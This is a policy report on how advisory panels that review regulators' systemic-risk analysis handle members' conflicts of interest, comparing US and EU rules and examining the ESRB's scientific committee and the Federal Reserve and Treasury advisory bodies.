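# Advisory panels without decision powers that review regulators' analysis of systemic risk, and how their conflicts of interest are managed

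## What these panels are and which tools exist for conflicts of interest

An advisory panel is a body of outside experts that gives a regulator advice the regulator is free to reject. Agencies that supervise banks, license reactors and medicines or set limits for pollutants have used such panels for decades, and the European Union has added one for its law on artificial intelligence. This report covers panels that examine a regulator's own risk analysis and the measures based on it. These panels are non-decisional, meaning that they cannot adopt, block or change a regulatory measure. The United States had 1,021 federal advisory committees of all kinds in the 2023 fiscal year, according to *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for Congress by Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024).

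The people best able to judge a risk analysis have often learned the subject by working for the regulated firms, and some still work there. This is the usual source of conflicts of interest, which are interests that could bias a panel member's advice or could reasonably be thought to. Excluding these people may leave a panel without practitioners' knowledge, but a panel full of them will have trouble persuading anyone that its advice is independent.

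### Why a regulator's analysis needs outside review

A risk model's output can depend on an assumption that the headline result doesn't show. Suppose two banks each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.01%. If both hold the same mortgages and always fail together, it is 1%, a hundred times higher. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, and only the analyst's choice of correlation differs. The staff who chose it may no longer see it as a choice, particularly if they trained in the same places and have spent years defending the model together. This is an ordinary form of groupthink, and a fair remedy is to have an outsider ask where the correlation came from.

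Outsiders also know things that agency staff do not. In WPSU's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026), Hilary Babcock, an infectious disease researcher who sat on a federal committee on hospital infection control, said that officials did not need help with the literature. But they did not work in hospitals, she said, and had little understanding of how to turn a finding into guidance that a hospital can follow.

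Regulators also depend on industry for data. Banks report their own exposures and AI developers run many of the tests on their own models, so regulated firms influence what gets measured and how. A panel can probe this data only if one of its members knows how firms produce it, and that member may well have worked for one.

It is also easier for a minister who has already announced a policy to put pressure on civil servants than on a professor with a post elsewhere. Juan Meza, an applied mathematician, told WPSU about a committee that advised the leadership of the US Department of Energy against an investment in supercomputers. The leadership reluctantly followed the advice. An astrophysicist who had advised NASA recalled advice that was not followed but that members still wanted on the record. These accounts come from former members, some of whose committees the government had recently closed.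 They make it plausible that outside advice sometimes works this way, but they don't show how often.

### Systemic risk, and why events rarely test the analysis

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads and damages a whole system. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the stability of the whole financial system, defines it as a risk of disruption in that system with potentially serious consequences for the real economy and the internal market. *Article 2 Definitions* of a European regulation on payment systems describes how one participant's failure to meet its obligations leaves others unable to meet theirs when they fall due, which may weaken confidence in the wider system.

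The two banks show why outcomes are a poor check on such an analysis. If the true probability of a double failure is 1% a year, the chance of seeing none in thirty years is 74%; if it is 0.01%, the chance is 99.7%. Thirty years without a double failure therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of about 1.35, although the two estimates differ a hundredfold. The evidence would be even weaker if the regulator had believed the higher estimate and made both banks hold more capital.

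The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" more broadly. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. A flaw in one model can be enough if thousands of products contain that model, without one firm causing another to fail as in finance.

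Assessments of AI models are even harder to check. For example, nobody can fully test a claim that a model would give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. If a year passes after release without an attack, the model may be harmless, its safeguards may have held, or perhaps nobody tried to use it for one. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, so a track record doesn't build up even slowly, as it does for banks. Because events reveal so few of the errors in these assessments, it matters a great deal whether competent people have reviewed the reasoning beforehand.

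### Kinds of panel and kinds of member

Advisory panels are legally distinct from boards that make decisions, but in practice the same people can serve on both. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025) excludes committees with primarily operational functions, such as making or implementing government decisions, from the rules on advisory committees. At the European Systemic Risk Board, an Advisory Scientific Committee advises the General Board, which makes the decisions. The committee's chair and two vice-chairs are also voting members of the General Board, so they can help write the advice and then vote on what to do with it.

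Panels also differ in how long they last. A standing panel learns the regulator's models over years and can see whether last year's advice had any effect, but its members come to know the staff well and may want reappointment. Members of a one-off panel, formed to examine a single study or accident, have no such ties to the staff and no reappointment to seek, but the panel disbands once it reports and cannot follow up on its advice.

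The most legally significant distinction is between members who serve in a personal capacity and those who represent an interest group. Someone serving in a personal capacity is an individual expert who owes the regulator independent judgement. A representative speaks for a group such as an industry association or a trade union and isn't expected to be impartial. In both the United States and Europe, the main conflict rules apply to members serving in a personal capacity but not to representatives, which creates an obvious temptation to classify members as representatives to avoid the rules.

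### Kinds of conflict

A conflict is financial when the member stands to gain or lose money, for example through fees, shares, a patent or a job offer. It is institutional when the interest belongs to the member's organisation, such as a university department that lives partly on industry grants. It is intellectual when the member's reputation depends on a particular answer, because the member invented the method under review or has campaigned against it. Rules concentrate on money, which is easy to count. Intellectual conflicts are probably at least as common among specialists, but a rule strict enough to remove them would exclude most people who have published on the subject.

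None of this amounts to a finding of bias. Advice is actually biased if it would have been different without the interest. A regulator can hardly ever show this for one person's vote, although researchers have measured average effects, most thoroughly on the US drug regulator's committees. The appearance of bias requires only that a reasonable observer would have doubts. The European Commission's *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) use one definition for both, covering any interest that may compromise a person's independence or that others may reasonably perceive as doing so. US law separates them. A criminal statute covers financial interests whether or not they sway anyone, and a different test covers cases in which, in the words of one department's *Ethics Handbook*, "your impartiality might be questioned".

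### The tools, applied to one expert

Suppose a banking regulator wants Dr Keller, a professor of statistics, on the panel that reviews its model of loan losses. She spends twenty days a year advising one large bank on its own loss models, for €50,000. The bank also funds a doctoral post in her department, and the regulator's model relies on an estimation method that she published. These ties give her a financial, an institutional and an intellectual conflict, respectively. But she also knows more than almost anyone outside the industry about how banks compile their loss data.

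The mildest tool is a declaration of interests, which is a written and often published statement of jobs, fees, holdings and other ties. Keller lists the bank, the fee and the doctoral post, and then takes part like everyone else. The panel loses only the expertise of candidates who refuse to publish their income. But the declaration does not change her advice, and readers cannot work out how much to discount it.

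Recusal means that a panel member withdraws from any item on which she has a conflict. This works well when the agenda consists of separate firms or products, because she can leave the room when the panel discusses her client and stay for the rest. It works badly for systemic risk because the loss model applies to every large bank, including her client. She would have to withdraw from all of the work under a strict reading of the rule and from none of it under a lenient one. When she does withdraw, the panel loses her expertise on the items she knows best.

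A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict, usually given because the panel needs the expertise. It does not fit in a ranking by strictness, since it loosens a duty of recusal, but it requires more than a declaration because an official has to decide that Keller's knowledge is worth the risk and put that in writing. The waiver lets the panel keep her but makes the panel less credible, particularly if waivers become routine and nobody has looked for an expert without a banking client.

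With balanced membership, the regulator accepts Keller's ties and might offset them by adding a consumer economist and a retired supervisor to the panel. Some seats will then go to people who know less about loss models than another expert like Keller would. Opposite leanings also probably won't cancel out if only one side can follow the technical argument. Still, balanced membership is the only one of these tools that does much about her intellectual conflict, provided that someone on the panel prefers a rival method.

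An exclusion rule bars people with a given tie from membership. The European Union regulation forbids any member of the General Board from having a function in the financial industry. The AI Act, as reproduced in law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, requires panel members to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. A rule against consulting for banks excludes Keller and everyone like her unless they give up their clients, which some will do to join a prestigious panel. In a field with a dozen specialists, most of them with industry contracts, the rule may leave too few people to do the work.

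The strictest tool is a cooling-off period, the time that must pass after a tie ends before a person may serve. If it lasts three years and Keller ends her tie to the bank today, her knowledge of how banks build their models will be three years old when she joins. That may be tolerable for loan losses, but with a technology that changes every few months, an expert would lose most of the knowledge that made them useful to the panel.

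### The American frame

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, after an inquiry into the growing number of committees that worked without a common policy and largely out of public view. The Act covers groups that the President or an agency sets up or controls to obtain advice, if at least one member comes from outside the federal government. According to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, its core requirements are that committees only advise, that their members represent a fair balance of views, and that their meetings and records are open to the public, with exceptions for matters such as trade secrets. The statute, reprinted in the GSA's *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (2013), also calls for safeguards to keep special interests and the appointing authority from inappropriately influencing the advice.

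The appointing authority still has most of the control over a committee. Under the current rules, which the General Services Administration rewrote in December 2025, a federal officer must call or approve every meeting, attend all of it, and may adjourn it. The officer also approves the agenda, except for presidential committees, so a committee cannot easily take up a subject that the agency wants to avoid. Unless a statute provides otherwise, a committee ends after two years if it is not renewed, and its members "serve at the pleasure" of whoever appointed them, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations. There is no general duty to reply, which would require the regulator to answer the advice and give reasons when it does not follow it. The President must report to Congress on what became of a committee's recommendations only if it is a presidential committee. The Act does not apply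 to committees of the Federal Reserve, and only one section of it applies to those of the National Academies, the country's main independent scientific advisers.

Recent events show how much the power to dismiss matters. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, which also ended a review board's unfinished investigation into a Chinese-linked hack of US telephone companies, according to CBS News' *DHS terminates all its advisory committees*. By August 2026 the administration had closed more than 100 science-focused committees, WPSU reported, citing an analysis in the journal *Nature*. The White House called them redundant, unnecessary or ineffective. The balance requirement is also a weak constraint. Walters found in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts generally either decline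 to review balance or defer heavily to the agency, because they see no usable legal standard in the requirement's wording.

Conflicts of interest come under a different law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, and breaking it is a crime. Experts who advise in a personal capacity usually count as special government employees, people who work for the government on no more than 130 days in a year. They may not take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests or those of certain others. *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a summary published by the Office of Government Ethics, lists these others as the person's spouse and minor children, business partners, an employer or an organisation the person helps to run, and a prospective employer. The ban applies only if there is a close causal link between the matter and the financial interest.

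Section 208 probably does not cover Keller unless the panel's advice would directly affect her own fees. The bank is her client, not her employer, so the statute does not automatically treat its interests as hers. The university is her employer, but a loss model would affect one doctoral post only remotely. If section 208 does not apply, the regulator would have to rely on the softer appearance test. If she owned shares in the bank, she would more likely need a waiver. The provision in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* allows one for an advisory committee member if the appointing official has reviewed the member's financial disclosure and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The public can obtain these waivers on request.

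Representatives face no such review. In 2004 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, criticised agencies for appointing experts as "representatives" of their own field, which exempted them from conflict-of-interest checks. The government's ethics office agreed that this was inappropriate. CSPI, a campaign group, later complained in its report *Twisted Advice* that some committees had then relabelled members without replacing them, and that many committees issued no waivers to justify members with conflicts. CSPI was arguing for a cause, but its complaint is consistent with the GAO's findings.

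### The European Commission's frame

The European Commission's rules of May 2016 govern its expert groups. There were around 660 groups and 460 sub-groups when the Commission described the system in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The groups act at the request of Commission departments, or of their chair with the departments' agreement. The Commission publishes their agendas, minutes and members' submissions, with the usual exceptions for confidential matters, and decides how much weight to give their advice. Members who are outvoted may have their reasons attached to the group's opinion.

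The rules sort members into five types. Type A members serve in a personal capacity and must act independently. Type B members are individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share. Type C members are organisations, including companies. Type D members are national authorities, and Type E members are other public bodies. Only Type A candidates must file a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes. A declared tie does not automatically disqualify a candidate. Officials, in principle from the unit that runs the group, assess the tie's nature and size and how far it might influence the advice. These officials know the subject, but they may also badly want the expert in the group.

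If the department finds a conflict, the European Commission rules give it three options. It can reject the application, appoint the person with restrictions, such as no part in drafting or no vote on certain items, or appoint the person as a Type B member after consulting the stakeholders concerned. The articles set no fixed cooling-off period. The Commission also can't easily pay an expert enough to give up the conflicting work, since members normally serve unpaid and receive at most €450 a day in exceptional cases, while Keller's bank pays her €2,500.

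Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, objected in *The Commission's new rules on Expert Groups* (2016) that the reform left big business free to dominate the groups. The European Ombudsman, whose inquiry overlapped with the reform, had seen significant room for improvement in transparency and wanted the public to be able to follow whose views had influenced the Commission. The Type B option is relevant to both complaints because it keeps a conflicted expert in the group under another heading. American auditors objected when agencies did this by mislabelling experts, but the Type B option does it openly. The register of expert groups would show that Keller represents the banks' common interest, and she would no longer have to file a declaration of interests.

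## Finance in the EU: the Advisory Scientific Committee of the European Systemic Risk Board

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors the stability of the EU's whole financial system, but it can't give orders. The EU set it up in 2010, after the financial crisis. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2014), a review of the board's first three years, traced its origin to gaps that the crisis had revealed: supervisors had worked along national lines and paid too little attention to how financial firms depend on one another. The President of the European Central Bank chairs the ESRB, and national central bank governors hold most of the votes on its General Board.

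The General Board can issue warnings about a risk and recommendations on what to do about it. A recommendation may go to a member state, a supervisor, the European Commission or another authority. The EU regulation requires the recipient to report what it has done and justify any inaction, a rule officials call "act or explain". If the ESRB finds the justification inadequate, it informs the European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, but it cannot impose a penalty. One early recommendation asked member states to create national authorities for systemic risk. By 2014 all of them had created one or were doing so, although a new banking law also required them to name an authority.

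This duty to reply applies to advice that the ESRB gives to others, but the regulation does not require the General Board to reply to advice from the ESRB's own scientific advisers.

### A committee that works on request

The ESRB has two advisory committees. The Advisory Technical Committee consists mostly of representatives of central banks and supervisors. The Advisory Scientific Committee consists of 15 outside experts and the chair of the technical committee.

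The ESRB's *Call for expressions of interest from external experts* (2026) asks the experts to improve methods for detecting risks and to help design and calibrate tools for limiting them. It also asks for an "open, independent and analytical review" of the ESRB's strategies and working methods. Of these tasks, the review comes closest to an outside check on a regulator's analysis. According to the ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee* page, members also join working groups with the technical committee and run a working paper series.

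The committee advises at the request of the ESRB's chair or the General Board, so formally it can't choose its own subjects. But it has some influence over the requests, because three of its members sit on the General Board.

The committee depends on the ESRB for information. The regulation entitles it to "all necessary means", but only the ESRB can request data from other authorities, and the ESRB normally receives totals that don't identify any single bank. To get figures on a particular bank, the ESRB has to explain why they matter for the financial system. Respondents to the Commission's 2014 review complained that repeated approval steps delayed the data and could delay warnings. Committee members must keep what they learn confidential, even after they leave.

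The ESRB may publish the committee's reports on its website only if the General Board authorises it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the board has ever held back a report it disliked. The published series reached number 4 in June 2014 and number 16 in December 2025, which suggests about one report a year.

### Who gets in, and who votes

The regulation calls for experts with experience in universities or other sectors, including small firms, trade unions, and providers and consumers of financial services. The ESRB's *Decision of the European Systemic Risk Board of 20 January 2011* (2011), which governs appointments, adds criteria that favour academics, such as a doctorate or equivalent, university experience, publications and the ability to review scientific work. In line with these criteria, 14 of the 15 experts on the committee's page hold the title of professor, and the other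 directs a department for financial markets.

Candidates answer a public call. The ESRB's Steering Committee, a group of 14 that prepares the General Board's meetings, assesses each one in writing and proposes names. The General Board can approve them or ask for others from the candidates the Steering Committee has not ruled out. Members serve renewable four-year terms. The General Board may dismiss a member for missing three regular meetings in a row without a health reason, for a conflict of interest, for breach of duty or for serious misconduct. Members are therefore better protected than American advisers who serve at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. But the General Board also decides renewals, so a member who hopes for a second term has a reason not to displease it.

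The committee's chair and two vice-chairs, who rotate as chair every 16 months, vote on the General Board. By the regulation's list, the board now has 37 voting members, so the three hold 8% of the votes. A recommendation needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, that is 25, so 13 votes can block one, and the three scientists could supply nearly a quarter of those. The current chair also sits on the Steering Committee and so helps choose the scientific committee's future members.

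The committee as a body therefore has no decision powers, but its three leading members do have votes. They vote only on warnings and recommendations, which are not binding, so this is a smaller exception to the committee's advisory role than it would be at an agency that issues licences. Their access probably matters more than their votes, because they can present the committee's findings directly to the governors in a confidential meeting. In return, they share responsibility for ESRB policy. If the committee later examines a recommendation that its chair voted for, the chair will be reviewing a decision he or she helped to make, and the regulation has no rule for that situation.

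### Strict rules for the chair, lenient ones for the rest

Like members of the General Board, the committee's chair and vice-chairs may not have a function in the financial industry, and they must sign a statement that they have none. They also may not have a function in a member state's central government. The other 12 experts face no such ban. The regulation even opens membership to providers of financial services, as long as they act impartially.

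All members serve in a personal capacity. They promise to act independently, file a declaration of interests every year and declare at each meeting any interest that bears on the agenda. The ESRB publishes the written declarations. Its 2011 decision allows dismissal for a conflict, but doesn't specify how large a tie must be to count as a conflict, who assesses the declarations or when a member must withdraw from a discussion. The decision also sets no cooling-off period. Members sign a separate code of conduct.

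Dr Keller, the statistics professor who consults for a bank, could apply for an ordinary seat and declare the bank as a client. She could chair the committee only if her twenty days of consulting a year did not count as a "function in the financial industry", which the regulation does not define. The ESRB's fees would not replace the €50,000 the bank pays her. Ordinary members receive €500 for attending a meeting in person and usually another €500 for preparation, up to €15,000 a year. The chair and vice-chairs can earn up to €35,000. An earlier ESRB *Call for expressions of interest from external experts*, which closed in June 2022, set the same two limits.

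The only applicants banned outright are employees of the European Central Bank, national central banks, supervisors and the other institutions that supply the General Board's members. The ESRB seems to have worried more about its advisers' independence from regulators than from banks. This makes sense for a committee meant to bring in an outside view, but it leaves industry ties to be managed through disclosure and the General Board's judgement.

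### What the published declarations reveal

Enrico Perotti (2024) declared in his *Commitment of Independence*, the set of forms that members sign, a temporary contract with the Swiss bank UBS to serve as an expert witness on Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds. Banks issue AT1 bonds to absorb losses, so investors may lose their money or receive shares instead if the bank gets into serious trouble. When UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, the Swiss authorities wrote these bonds down to zero, and investors went to court. A committee on systemic risk might well have to discuss how regulators should treat such bonds.

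Perotti explained that the task required an academic review and would not use any information from his work for the ESRB or the Dutch central bank. He added that the Dutch central bank's compliance officer had accepted it as admissible. His form is more informative than most because it names the client and the subject and mentions a check. But that officer worked for the central bank, where Perotti spent one day a week as a senior adviser. The form records no assessment by the ESRB, although there may have been one. It also doesn't give the fee, so a reader can't tell whether it was a few days' pay or a large part of a year's income.

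It is also unclear how Perotti's job at the central bank fit the ESRB's rule against central bank employees applying. He may have advised the bank without being its employee, or taken the post after he joined the committee. The 2011 decision bars such employees only from applying, while the 2026 call bars members from being central bank employees at all. Perotti was not the only member with a central bank post. In June 2014, Central Banking's *Europe's 'bloated' banking system could be harming growth, says ESRB committee* described another member, Claudia Buch, as vice-president of the Bundesbank. Perotti no longer appears on the committee's page.

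Stephen Cecchetti's *Commitment of Independence* (2024) lists posts at two universities, majority ownership of a textbook, and shares and bonds held through index funds and retirement accounts. He also signed the additional statement for a chair or vice-chair that he had no function in the financial industry. An index fund spreads money over so many firms that no single ESRB decision is likely to affect him much, and a reader can judge this without knowing how much he has invested.

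In *Declaration of Member's Interests*, Richard Portes listed "Pension investments" under direct interests, without names or amounts. These may be as harmless as Cecchetti's funds, but the entry would also cover a pension concentrated in bank shares. In *Commitment of Independence*, Robin Lumsdaine (2024) listed her professorships, two journals and fellowships at two research organisations, and left the space for indirect interests blank. Cecchetti wrote "None" in every space where he had nothing to declare. Lumsdaine probably meant the same, but she may have overlooked the space.

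The forms show what kinds of ties a member has reported and sometimes name the client. They have no fields for amounts, contract dates, or whether the ESRB saw a problem and what it did about it. They also don't show whether the member stayed out of any discussion. Some ties may be visible only elsewhere. The committee's page, for instance, lists one member as Cevian Capital Professor of Finance and another as DWS Senior Chair in Finance, posts named after two investment firms. The titles don't show whether the firms still fund the posts or have any say over their holders. Adding income bands, start and end dates, and a line for the ESRB's assessment would answer most of these questions with little extra work.

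### "Is Europe Overbanked?"

The committee has criticised policy in public. Its report *Is Europe Overbanked?* (Pagano, Langfield and colleagues, 2014) argued that the EU's banking system had grown so large that further growth probably added nothing to the economy or even harmed it. EU banks had assets worth 274% of GDP in 2013, compared with 83% in the United States, or 145% after adjustments for accounting rules and two large mortgage firms. The 20 largest European banks accounted for all of the growth in bank assets relative to GDP since 1996.

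The report also showed how an official measure can miss a growing risk. The median large European bank's equity, which absorbs its losses, fell from about 6% of assets in the late 1990s to just over 3% by 2008. Over roughly the same period, the ratio that regulators relied on, which weights assets by their estimated risk, stayed at around 8%.

EU lawmakers had just passed higher capital requirements, common supervision and new rules for failing banks, and some policymakers wanted to wait and see whether these were enough. Pagano and colleagues called this complacent. They cited research by IMF economists, who found that the share prices of large euro area banks and the cost of insuring their debt had not reacted significantly when the Commission announced such reforms. In its report, the committee listed further options, including an end to tax advantages for debt, tougher competition policy,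 higher capital requirements and the separation of lending from securities trading. It described these as an outline rather than precise recommendations.

Martin Hellwig, who co-wrote the report, had co-written a book the year before arguing that banks should fund themselves with far more equity. The report cites the book and includes higher capital requirements among its options. Committee members could have a stake in the report's conclusions without a financial tie. Declarations rarely capture intellectual interests of this kind, since the ESRB's form asks for them only under "other interests or facts". Hellwig's interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and seven other committee members worked on the report.

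The General Board discussed an earlier note on very large banking systems in June 2013, and discussed the committee's work again before the report was published. According to a disclaimer in the report, the views in it are not warnings or recommendations by the ESRB. The General Board does not have to reply to the committee, so it did not have to explain which of the ideas it accepted.

The committee's report had little visible effect on legislation. It supported a law to separate lending from trading, which the Commission had proposed in January 2014, but lawmakers never adopted the law and the Commission eventually withdrew it. The EU did later introduce a minimum ratio of capital to unweighted assets, which the report had also favoured. But the ratio was already planned under an international agreement before the report appeared, so the committee deserves little credit for it.

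The Commission's review appeared two months after the report and drew on 137 consultation responses. It named over-banking among the subjects of the ESRB's "important analytical work". Respondents noted that the scientific committee produced less than the technical committee but generally found its work more innovative. Some proposed merging the two to combine the technical committee's regular output with the scientific committee's original thinking. The Commission said there might be room to make the advisory committees more efficient, but the regulation still keeps them separate after amendments in 2019 and 2025.

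The same review credits the technical committee with preparing the recommendation on national authorities, which had a far more visible result than anything the review attributes to the scientists. The technical committee probably achieved more here because its members come from the institutions that must carry out the ESRB's recommendations. They know what those institutions will accept, but their position also makes them less likely to call a policy complacent.

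### The 2025 report on artificial intelligence

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) examines how the use of AI could spread or amplify financial trouble. Cecchetti and Lumsdaine are members of the committee; their two co-authors do not appear on its member list. The report ranks eleven features of AI by importance, starting with the difficulty of monitoring AI systems, followed by dependence on a small number of providers and the widespread use of similar models. Institutions that use similar models have the same problem as the two banks that hold the same mortgages.

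The report also argues that the EU's AI Act and American state laws focus on protecting individuals and therefore leave most sources of systemic risk in finance unaddressed. It proposes adjusting capital and liquidity requirements, making wider use of automatic trading halts when prices move too far, and labelling financial products that use AI. It also suggests that AI providers should bear some of the losses their systems cause. Supervisors would need better computers and more skilled staff, since those who rely on conventional tools "will be blind to emerging risks". Cecchetti and colleagues still thought that existing types of policy tool would probably suffice after recalibration. They limited this judgement to developments up to autumn 2025 and warned that larger changes might call for an entirely new approach.

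A footnote discloses that Google's NotebookLM, an AI tool, wrote the first draft of the executive summary, which the authors then edited extensively. This is helpful because Google is one of the providers the report discusses. Ties to research organisations are harder to weigh. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, the Center for Financial Stability promoted the report as a "superb piece" by its senior fellow Lumsdaine and her colleagues. Her declaration lists the fellowship but not the center's funders, which the form does not ask for.

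It is too early to expect much from legislators. According to the report, all of its proposals need further analysis, and it gives no figure for how far capital requirements should change. In a May 2026 press release, the ESRB (2026) cited the report as recent work by the committee but mentioned no warning or recommendation that had followed.

The press release announced the search for new members, who are to start by May 2027. The call still bars the chair and vice-chairs from roles in the financial industry, but it does not add an equivalent ban on roles at AI developers. An economist who works for an AI developer could therefore chair the committee while it studies the risks of AI in finance, as long as the economist declares the job and the General Board does not object.

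## Finance in the US: outside reviewers of stress-test models and financial research

The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, turns its risk analysis directly into requirements, unlike the ESRB, whose recommendations are not binding. In its annual stress tests, the Fed estimates how the largest banks would fare in a hypothetical recession and uses the results to help set how much capital each bank must hold. Its Model Validation Council, a panel of professors, advises on how the Fed checks the models used in the tests. The Treasury also had a panel for its research on financial stability, the Financial Research Advisory Committee, which, unlike the Fed's council, included people from financial firms.

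### From an imaginary recession to a capital requirement

A supervisory stress test begins with a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises to 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Fed's models use the scenario and data reported by the banks to estimate each bank's losses and income. The Fed then projects how much capital each bank would have left. In the results that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in June, the banks' projected losses totaled more than $708 billion and their aggregate capital fell by 1.6 percentage points.

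The last step normally turns the projected fall in capital into a requirement. If a bank's capital is projected to drop from 12% to 9% of its risk-weighted assets, the three points go into its stress capital buffer, which it must hold on top of the ordinary minimum. If a different model of credit card losses produced a four-point drop, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would need about $10 billion more capital. Banks therefore care a great deal about the details of these models.

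### Professors who advise on the checking

Some Fed staff build the models, and others validate them by testing whether each model is sound and properly implemented. The Federal Reserve (2012) set up the council to advise on the quality of this validation, not on the models themselves. The council doesn't approve models or results.

The first six members of the Federal Reserve's Model Validation Council were all professors. The six listed on the council's page in October 2024 were also professors, and none had been on the original panel. The Fed sought industry's views separately, at a two-day symposium in Boston in September 2012, where bankers could discuss modelling methods without joining the council.

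The council's page lists each member's university post but no outside work, and it gives no conflict rule, appointment procedure or term length. The Federal Reserve's *Approach to Supervisory Model Development and Validation* describes the members as academics not affiliated with the Fed. Dr Keller, the statistics professor with a banking client, would fit that description. As at the ESRB, the stated requirement is independence from the regulator. The Fed may well have internal rules on banking ties, and section 208 would apply to any member it appoints as a special government employee. But the council's page has nothing comparable even to the brief declarations that the ESRB publishes for its advisers.

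It is also unclear from the page whether members can see confidential models or bank data. To advise on validation, they would almost certainly need to see the validators' procedures and probably some of their reports, but not every model. The page has no links to the council's advice and no mention of a duty for the Fed to reply. As a Fed committee, the council is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and records.

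This secrecy fits poorly with one of the Fed's stated aims for the council, strengthening confidence in the integrity and independence of its model checks, because outsiders can only trust the members' reputations. The council's role is also easy to overstate. In *UC Berkeley Fed Stress-Test Expert Available to Speak About New Results*, Tom offered journalists an interview with Nancy Wallace, then the council's chair, and said the council assessed the Fed's stress-test models. A journalist could easily have concluded that outside professors had checked the models and found them sound.

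### What the inspector general found in 2015

*The Board Identified Areas of Improvement for Its Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), an evaluation by the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, shows how much the council could have advised on. Since 2011 the Fed had given banks guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong, and its head of supervision expected Fed staff to follow it too. Large banks generally had validators who worked full-time all year, while the Fed used about 85 of its own staff, who reviewed models for two months alongside their normal jobs.

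Developers could still change a model after those two months. Several reviewers told the inspectors that they could not check late changes before the Fed used the model. Some reviewed the changes a year later, and others had not known about them. The Fed's own validators had already found that models with substantial late changes had a significantly higher risk of error.

The inspectors also found that the validation reports made the checks look more complete than they were. Nine of the ten reviewers they interviewed described an obstacle, such as too little time or trouble understanding a model's documentation, but only three had recorded any in their reports. One team didn't validate a vendor's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and left this reason out of its report. For systemic risk, wide use makes validation more important, since all users share any error in the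 model.

The evaluation barely covers the council. It includes the council in an organisation chart and describes its role in one sentence. The inspectors interviewed the council's chair for an outside expert's perspective, but the evaluation describes no advice the council gave, and none of the eight recommendations concerns it.

According to the inspectors, the Fed's validation unit discovered the staffing problem in March 2014, almost two years after the council was created. In December of that year, the unit also reported fundamental weaknesses in how the Fed governed its models. It noted that Fed examiners would typically have required a bank with similar weaknesses to address them. Because the council's advice was not published, it is unclear whether the council prompted these reviews, missed the problems, or raised them earlier without result.

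The inspector general's recommendations are much easier to trace. They asked the Fed to track reviewers' skills, assign new reviewers to each model over time and independently validate all material late changes. Fed management answered every recommendation in writing, and the inspectors assessed each answer and planned to follow up. When the evaluation appeared, the Fed was already moving to full-time validators, who now assess each model every year and take no part in building it. An inspector general has standing and staff that a panel of professors lacks, but the Fed could publish the council's recommendations and its replies in the same way.

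### A Treasury committee with seats for industry

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to supply regulators with data and analysis on threats to financial stability. Its advisory committee was subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so the public can learn far more about it than about the Fed's council. The Treasury Department's *Charter Financial Research Advisory Committee* (2024) allowed up to 40 unpaid members, provided for about two public meetings a year and made the committee's advice explicitly non-binding. A federal officer prepared and approved every agenda, so the committee could not formally start work on its own.

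The first 30 members included two Nobel laureates in economics and business leaders, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Treasury Department Names 30 to Financial Research Advisory Committee* (2012). WatersTechnology's *OFR Names Advisory Committee Members* reported later appointees from Goldman Sachs, UBS, Northern Trust and the data company Interactive Data. By February 2025 the committee had shrunk to 13 members. The Office of Financial Research's *Committee Members and Biographies* (2025) lists Simon Potter, a vice chair at the hedge fund Millennium, and Greg Hopper, a fellow at the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. Hopper had been responsible for stress testing at Goldman Sachs and led its risk division's work on the Fed's annual capital review. He knew how a bank prepares for the test, which a professor could probably learn only by consulting for a bank.

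The charter allowed the Treasury to appoint members either as special government employees or as representatives, who are exempt from section 208. In October 2024 the committee discussed the office's hedge fund monitor. A hedge fund executive might need a waiver to discuss what data such funds must report if appointed as a special government employee, but would not need one as a representative.

Two biographies suggest that the Treasury may have blurred this distinction. John Ryding, who runs an economics consultancy, was there to represent "the views of financial research economists", and Marc Sumerlin, another consultant, to represent "financial regulatory advisors". It is hard to see how anyone could speak for a whole profession, and the GAO had objected to such appointments in 2004. The biographies don't give either man's legal status, so the Treasury may have appointed both as special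 government employees and worded the descriptions badly.

The Office of Financial Research's *OFR Accepting Applications for Financial Research Advisory Committee* (2022) describes two kinds of vetting, FBI checks and tax checks. These can uncover a criminal record or unpaid taxes, but they are not designed to assess whether a client might influence a member's advice.

### What the committee recommended, and how it faded

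The list of meetings on the Office of Financial Research's *Financial Research Advisory Committee* page suggests that the committee's work became less formal over time. The committee made recommendations at several early meetings, and in February 2015 the office reported its progress on earlier ones. Working groups delivered reports until 2019, on subjects such as loans to heavily indebted companies and the replacement of LIBOR, an interest rate benchmark. From 2020 on, the meeting summaries mention only discussions.

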